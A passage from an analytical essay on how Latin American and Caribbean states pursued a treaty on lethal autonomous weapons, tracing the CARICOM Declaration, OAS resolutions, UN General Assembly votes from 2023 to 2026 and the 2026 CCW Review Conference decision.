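*Caribbean Moving Against "Killer Robots"* (Richards, 2023) connects the Declaration with rising murder rates in Jamaica, Trinidad and Tobago and the Bahamas. Richards wrote the article for a media project run jointly with Soka Gakkai, one of the organisers, so it is not an independent account. But its point about crime has support elsewhere. In June 2023 the OAS General Assembly had acknowledged the "severe implications" of illegal firearms for the security of small Caribbean states.

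The CARICOM governments want the treaty to deal with the risk that autonomous weapons pass from armies or dealers to armed groups, terrorists and criminals. They also want it to take account of "internal and domestic security, including law enforcement and border security". Most Caribbean states are far more likely to meet such a weapon in the hands of a gang than on a battlefield. CARICOM made the same point in its release, noting that war and humanitarian law had dominated the global debate.

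A treaty on autonomous weapons would bind governments, but gangs already break the law when they buy or build weapons. A ban could reduce the supply if the countries that make the weapons joined it, and rules on transfers and storage could make diversion harder. However, firearms are still trafficked into the Caribbean despite treaties on them. A gang might also build a crude autonomous weapon from a commercial drone and freely available software, which no arms treaty would easily prevent.

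The Caribbean governments seem to have recognised that national laws would also be needed. The Declaration mentions national legislation to follow an international instrument. Armour said he would recommend such legislation to his cabinet and, if ministers accepted, send the matter to the country's Law Reform Commission.

The reference to law enforcement can mean that police may have to face criminals with autonomous weapons, or that they may want such weapons themselves. *Human Impacts Of Autonomous Weapons In The Region*, a report by the Trinidadian broadcaster TTT, paraphrases Lieutenant Colonel Michael Jones, the head of IMPACS, as saying at the opening that the technology would affect how "we police communities, secure our borders, and fight wars". If the ban on weapons that target people also applies outside war, it would stop Caribbean police from using them against gangs. The governments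 went ahead with the ban, although a government under pressure over its murder rate could come to regret that limit.

They also called for attention to "digital dehumanisation", the theme of the campaign's meeting in San José, and to discrimination on grounds such as race, nationality, class and religion. These risks are at least as great at a border crossing as in war, because a sensor system that reads some faces or bodies less accurately will make more mistakes with those people.

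The delegations varied in how forcefully they spoke. Belize wanted CARICOM's members to help start treaty negotiations. Barbados acknowledged that the weapons could bring "significant military advantage" before raising ethical and practical concerns. Sir Ronald Sanders, Antigua and Barbuda's representative at the OAS, told the conference that the weapons were "a clear and present danger to the Caribbean". He urged action to ban them but acknowledged that not all governments agreed.

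### Why the Caribbean prefers the General Assembly

In the Declaration, the states encourage "engagement on AWS matters within the UN General Assembly and other inclusive multilateral forums" (AWS means autonomous weapons systems). At Belén, the states had named only the CCW and referred to other forums in general terms. The emphasis therefore changed within half a year, at least for the Caribbean.

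Caribbean states outside the CCW can only observe the Geneva talks, but all 14 of CARICOM's sovereign members can vote in the General Assembly, where they have some influence if they vote together. The governments agreed to keep a unified position wherever the subject comes up, which makes a joint vote more likely.

The General Assembly also suits the subjects that Caribbean governments care about. Human Rights Watch (2024) argues that work under the Assembly would leave more room for ethics, human rights law and the spread of the weapons, all of which earlier talks had neglected. The CCW is part of the laws of war, so a delegation that wants to discuss gangs or border guards in Geneva first has to persuade every other delegation that these subjects belong on the agenda.

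The July workshop was about joining the CCW, so the preference did not mean leaving it. Melanie Regimbal, a UN disarmament official, told Richards that the idea was to bring in many of the Caribbean states still outside it. A state that joined would gain a vote and, under the consensus rule, a veto, but it could not override other states' vetoes.

Changing the forum does not give small states the lawyers and technical advisers they need for treaty negotiations, and a Caribbean mission to the UN may have only a few diplomats for all subjects. In the Declaration, the states asked international organisations, development partners, companies and universities for money, technical help and training so that they could "meaningfully engage" in the talks. The third undertaking from Belén, cooperation with outside organisations, had offered the same kind of support in more general terms.

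### Regional texts in 2024

The OAS General Assembly returned to the subject in Asunción in June 2024, in a new resolution on international law, AG/RES. 3030. Its members took note of the CARICOM Declaration and its call for the urgent pursuit of a binding instrument but, as before, did not call for a treaty themselves. The humanitarian-law section, as printed in the OAS's *Declaraciones y resoluciones aprobadas por la Asamblea General* (2024), does not mention Belén.

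The OAS members borrowed from the Caribbean wording. The CARICOM Declaration, as Richards quotes it, lists dangers including the spread of the weapons, unintended escalation, ethical concerns, digital dehumanisation and wider effects on people and society. The OAS members adopted nearly the same list, but they replaced "digital dehumanisation" with "la ausencia de control humano en el uso de la fuerza" (the absence of human control in the use of force) and left out CARICOM's clause on discrimination.

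The 2024 section also lacks the phrase "meaningful human control", the draft Protocol VI and the paragraph on Article 36. The United States had objected to all three the year before. In the provisional text, it attached no footnote to the 2024 section, though it did attach one to the next section, on arms companies. Whether or not the drafters had the earlier objections in mind, the 2024 wording was easier for the United States to accept and less useful to treaty supporters.

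The members recalled that humanitarian law applies to all weapons, past, present and future, including autonomous ones. Governments that oppose a treaty can cite this as proof that the law already covers the problem, while supporters of one can agree with it and still maintain that the law needs more precise rules.

Campaigners had tried to get more from the meeting. The Paraguayan digital rights organisation TEDIC showed an exhibition at three events around the assembly and lobbied there with a manager from FUNPADEM, the foundation that had helped organise the Belén conference. TEDIC's *Re(x)sisting digital dehumanization* reports that Raúl Benítez became the first Paraguayan member of parliament to sign the campaign's pledge in support of a treaty, though his signature does not commit his government.

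Two other regional texts from 2024 are less closely related to the Belén Communiqué. In July, the Latin American and Caribbean Parliament (Parlatino), which brings together members of national parliaments, adopted a declaration on artificial intelligence. In its passage on military uses, Parlatino's *Declaracion sobre Inteligencia Artificial* (2024) describes autonomous weapons as a serious danger to peace and security, a concern that the states at Belén shared. Earlier, on 1 March, the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States (CELAC) held a summit in Kingstown, the capital of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, where its leaders stressed the "full validity" of the Zone of Peace, as CELAC's *Draft Declaration of Kingstown* (2024) records. The zone was one of the reasons given at Belén, but a reference to it does not by itself commit anyone to a treaty on autonomous weapons.

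The states at Belén had also promised to continue their regional discussions and work out possible recommendations. The Port of Spain conference is the clearest continuation. Eleven of the 29 states listed as participants at Belén belong to CARICOM, which seven months later had a specific recommendation on what a treaty should prohibit. It is less clear whether the Latin American states held similar talks, or whether all 33 states ever met again to agree on the two bans. In October 2023, diplomats at the United Nations listed the Costa Rican and Trinidadian conferences together in the preamble of a draft resolution on autonomous weapons.

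## From the regional position to the United Nations, 2023 to 2026

The October 2023 draft was the resolution Costa Rica had promised to present with Austria and Mexico, in line with the Belén Communiqué. Foreign minister André (2023), who made that promise, also complained in *Discurso del canciller Arnoldo André en la 78 Asamblea General* that the Security Council was paralysed and welcomed a more active General Assembly on peace and security.

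### What resolution 78/241 started

The Assembly adopted the draft on 22 December 2023 as resolution 78/241, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Its preamble acknowledges the "important contribution" of four meetings that year, in The Hague, Costa Rica, Luxembourg, and Trinidad and Tobago. It names the Costa Rican conference but not its communiqué, and it doesn't repeat the communiqué's demand for a treaty.

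The states asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on autonomous weapons, invite those of organisations, scientists and companies, and report within a year. They also put the subject on the agenda of the next session. The Caribbean states outside the CCW could now submit their views to a formal UN process, but the resolution did not start negotiations. The states directed the work back to Geneva by stressing the urgent need to act "in particular through" the expert group.

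A government could therefore vote for the resolution without wanting a treaty. The United States did so when the First Committee approved the draft on 1 November 2023. According to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023), the US delegate welcomed the Secretary-General's report but rejected any parallel process that would weaken the expert group. Australia, Japan, Poland and South Korea also voted in favour but insisted that the CCW be the main forum.

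### Speaking for the signatories in Geneva

Two weeks later Costa Rica took the regional position to the CCW's annual meeting, held from 15 to 17 November, where it spoke for the CCW members among the 36 signatories of the Belén and Ibero-American texts. *CCW Operates in the Dark for Lowest Common Denominator Outcomes* (Varella and Acheson, 2023) reports that the group supported a binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations. The group called a CCW protocol one way to get it, which left the choice of forum open, as the communiqué had. It also wanted rules that preserved "predictability, proportionality and explainability", which is more specific than anything in the four undertakings from Belén.

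At the meeting, Russia objected to the normal participation of observers, and after a day of argument the Argentine chair, Federico Villegas, had to hold the whole session informally. Delegations then discussed the expert group's new mandate behind closed doors. According to papers of the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties (2025), the group was to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging what kind of instrument it would be. It would meet for ten days a year and report to the Seventh Review Conference in 2026.

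Varella and Acheson, who write for a disarmament organization that wants a treaty, thought the mandate's wording gave an illusion of approaching negotiations. That was a little harsh, because the group later agreed on a set of elements. But the mandate was much less than the 36 had asked for.

### How the region voted

The First Committee also voted on an autonomous weapons resolution in each of the next three years, and the sponsors gradually asked for more.

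| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report on states' views |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Talks in New York, open to all states |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Completion of the experts' elements "with a view to future negotiations" |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | An advance to negotiations within the CCW |

In 2023 no Latin American or Caribbean state opposed the resolution or abstained, though some may have been absent. The committee also voted separately on several paragraphs, and Nicaragua abstained on one that noted a Human Rights Council resolution about new military technology. The committee voted 147 to 4 to keep the paragraph naming the Costa Rican conference, with Belarus, Mali, North Korea and Russia against. Iran objected to that paragraph because one of the events had deliberately excluded some member states, but the official summary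 doesn't identify the event.

The region first split a year later, when Nicaragua was its only state to abstain on the second resolution, 79/62, which the full Assembly adopted on 2 December 2024, according to the list in Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024). It is unclear why Nicaragua abstained, or whether it had adopted the communiqué at all. Even if it had, abstaining on a resolution about consultations did not directly break a promise to promote negotiations, though it was not what the other signatories had hoped for. The official record in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) shows 166 votes in favour, 3 against and 15 abstentions, with nine members not voting.

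The Assembly adopted the third resolution, 80/57, on 1 December 2025 by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. The totals alone do not show whether any of the 13 states that opposed it or abstained were from Latin America or the Caribbean. In the committee vote of 29 October 2026, the five opponents were Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States, so no government in the region opposed the call to negotiate. Nine states abstained, including China, and one or more of the others may have been from the region.

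Sponsorship is a better sign of commitment, because a sponsor puts its name to the text before the vote. Eleven of the region's 33 states sponsored the first resolution. UN General Assembly records list Costa Rica, Ecuador, Mexico, and Trinidad and Tobago among the original sponsors, and Antigua and Barbuda, the Bahamas, Barbados, Belize, the Dominican Republic, Guatemala and Honduras among those that joined later. Ten states from the region were sponsors in 2024. UN General Assembly records for that year add Brazil and Paraguay and no longer include the Bahamas, Barbados or Belize. Cuba and Venezuela were among the states that submitted the third draft, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), although Russia had opposed both earlier resolutions.

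Brazil's position changed the most. In 2023 it voted in favour only because the expert group "might benefit from the fresher views of a wider audience". The same day it abstained on a resolution about the treaty banning cluster munitions, arguing that negotiations parallel to the CCW weakened the convention. Within three years it was among the states demanding a mandate to negotiate, though still within the CCW.

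Argentina had helped write the draft Protocol VI and explained its 2023 vote in similar terms. It wanted to give the talks new momentum and hear from states that don't usually take part in the CCW. It also voted for the 2024 resolution, but did not sponsor the resolution in either year.

### The case against

Russia made the fullest opposing case in 2023. Its delegate said that international law already applies in full to these weapons and needs no adaptation, and that Russia opposed both a binding instrument and a moratorium. He called the resolution unbalanced because it dealt only with risks. In his view, the weapons can be more effective than a human operator, reduce errors, and help with defence and the fight against terrorists.

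He also called the expert group the only ideal forum, because it includes the states that do the relevant research and it balances humanitarian concerns against legitimate defence interests. India likewise warned that parallel processes would duplicate effort. China said that a new discussion in the Assembly would do harm, and that the drafters had confused "lethal autonomous weapons" with "autonomous weapons". Poland, which voted in favour, doubted that other forums had the necessary technical and diplomatic capacity.

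Russia's two main arguments were that the law needs no adaptation and that the CCW is the right forum, but the first would leave the CCW's expert group with nothing to negotiate. The CCW appeals to Russia mainly because Russia can block a treaty there. Pakistan argued for the forum more convincingly. It wanted a new protocol, voted for the resolution and asked only that other UN bodies play a complementary role.

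Whether existing law suffices depends on the weapon. Türkiye, which abstained, said that lethal autonomous weapons without meaningful human control already conflict with humanitarian law. A treaty that only confirmed this would change little. But humanitarian law allows soldiers to kill enemy soldiers, so it does not obviously forbid a supervised sentry gun that fires only at them. A state that wants to ban such a gun because it targets people needs a new rule.

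The opponents' best argument is that some important states might not join. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news article, points out that a protocol without China, North Korea, Russia and the United States would bind Japan and leave its neighbours' weapons unregulated. Costa Rica has no army and would give up nothing by joining, so it has less reason than Japan to worry about this risk.

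### Back to Geneva

The second resolution led to informal consultations in New York in May 2025. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* describes them as the first such talks in New York to include all states. Maritza Chan of Costa Rica spoke at the opening as chair of the First Committee. The programme in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) includes a session on regional conferences. The Assembly did not turn the consultations into negotiations, and in its 2025 resolution it again asked the CCW's members to complete their work.

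The sponsors could have asked the Assembly to convene a negotiating conference by majority vote, as it had done for the nuclear ban in 2016. They probably held back because many of their supporters had voted yes on the understanding that the CCW would remain the main forum.

By September 2025, 42 states had told the expert group that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of its draft, according to Stop Killer Robots. A year later the group agreed on its set of elements, which define a lethal autonomous weapons system as one that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator's intervention. The definition excludes cases where the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and the timing. Under the elements, states should keep the weapons under responsible human command, limit the types of target, the duration and the area, and be able to stop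 an attack where feasible. They should also guard against biased data and operators' tendency to trust machines too much.

The ICRC objected that the group had agreed only on general principles of existing law, not on the content of new prohibitions and restrictions. The elements did not include a widely supported ban on unpredictable weapons or a ban on weapons that target people, the two that the Caribbean governments had endorsed in the CARICOM Declaration. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reports that American and Russian representatives had removed or weakened widely supported provisions.

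### Three proposals and a decision

In October 2026 Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the experts negotiate a new protocol in three sessions in 2027. Like the communiqué, their proposal left open what to ban. They argued that states should settle the remaining disagreements during negotiations instead of holding another round of discussion.

Elmer Schialer, Peru's ambassador, proposed a slower version. The CCW's members had chosen him to chair one of the Review Conference's main committees. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that Schialer released a draft mandate on 23 October and began closed consultations on it five days later. He was seeking a compromise as a conference official, so the draft is not evidence of Peru's national position. The draft still included Belén's main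 demand, the negotiation of a binding text.

The United States wanted a non-binding document. In a working paper of 4 November, it argued that governments could apply such a document without waiting for ratification and revise it as technology and military practice changed. It also said nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

| | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
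| Seven states | Draft protocol | 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Schialer | Draft protocol | 2028 | 15 days a year |
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Decision of the Review Conference | Document whose legal force remains open | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

The Review Conference opened on 16 November. Halfway through, observers counted 98 countries in favour of a treaty, according to ABC Color's *Casi un centenar de países muestran su apoyo a un tratado* (2026). On the last scheduled day, *Reunión de la ONU sobre "robots asesinos" encara recta final sin consenso* (2026), a news agency story carried by the Costa Rican broadcaster Teletica, reported that Russia was still opposed.

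The talks ran on until the early hours of 21 November. The Guardian blamed Russian objections for the failure of the negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of its report, *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). The final document doesn't name the states that objected. According to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), the conference president, Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, said only that some countries had rejected the word "negotiate" and that delegations had settled on "elaborate".

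日本時事新聞 gives the most detailed account of the final document, CCW/CONF.VII/11. The experts are to write, by consensus, a document on how humanitarian law applies to these weapons and how states should implement it. They will also consider whether the law needs codifying or developing. Their 2028 report must make a recommendation on the document's legal nature, including whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol. The group meets next from 1 to 5 March 2027.

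This is some progress on the 2023 mandate, because the experts will now draft the document itself and have two years instead of three. But recommending a protocol also requires consensus. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) treats the result as a minimal agreement, and the ICRC called it a missed opportunity.

Thöni expected the work to clarify which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which ones states can regulate. That may fall short of the new prohibitions the Ibero-American leaders called for in 2023.

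Costa Rica had sponsored all three earlier resolutions but was not one of the seven states behind the October proposal. It is unclear why Costa Rica stayed out or what it asked for during the conference week.

### How much of this came from Belén

The joint statement by 70 states in October 2022 and the draft Protocol VI both came before the conference. Austria, which put forward the 2024 resolution, would have been interested in the subject without a regional communiqué. The first resolution also did not depend on the region's votes, since the draft would have passed by at least 131 votes to 5 without any of the region's 33 states.

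The main evidence for a causal link is André's statement that the resolution followed from what the region had agreed. A foreign minister has good reason to present a national initiative as a regional one, but Costa Rica made the connection before the vote rather than afterwards to claim credit, and repeated it in substance when it spoke for the signatories in Geneva. Belén probably helped Costa Rica recruit sponsors and gave it the standing to speak for others.

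Five of the eleven regional sponsors in 2023 were CARICOM members, whose own conference had ended weeks before the draft appeared. That conference is a more immediate explanation for their support, though the earlier one in Belén may have helped build that support.

The connection is weaker in the later documents. The 2025 draft resolution does not mention the regional conferences, and its sponsors refer instead to the Secretary-General's calls for a treaty. In 2026, Brazil, Mexico and Panama pursued the same goal with four partners from Europe and the Pacific rather than with the other states that had adopted the communiqué.
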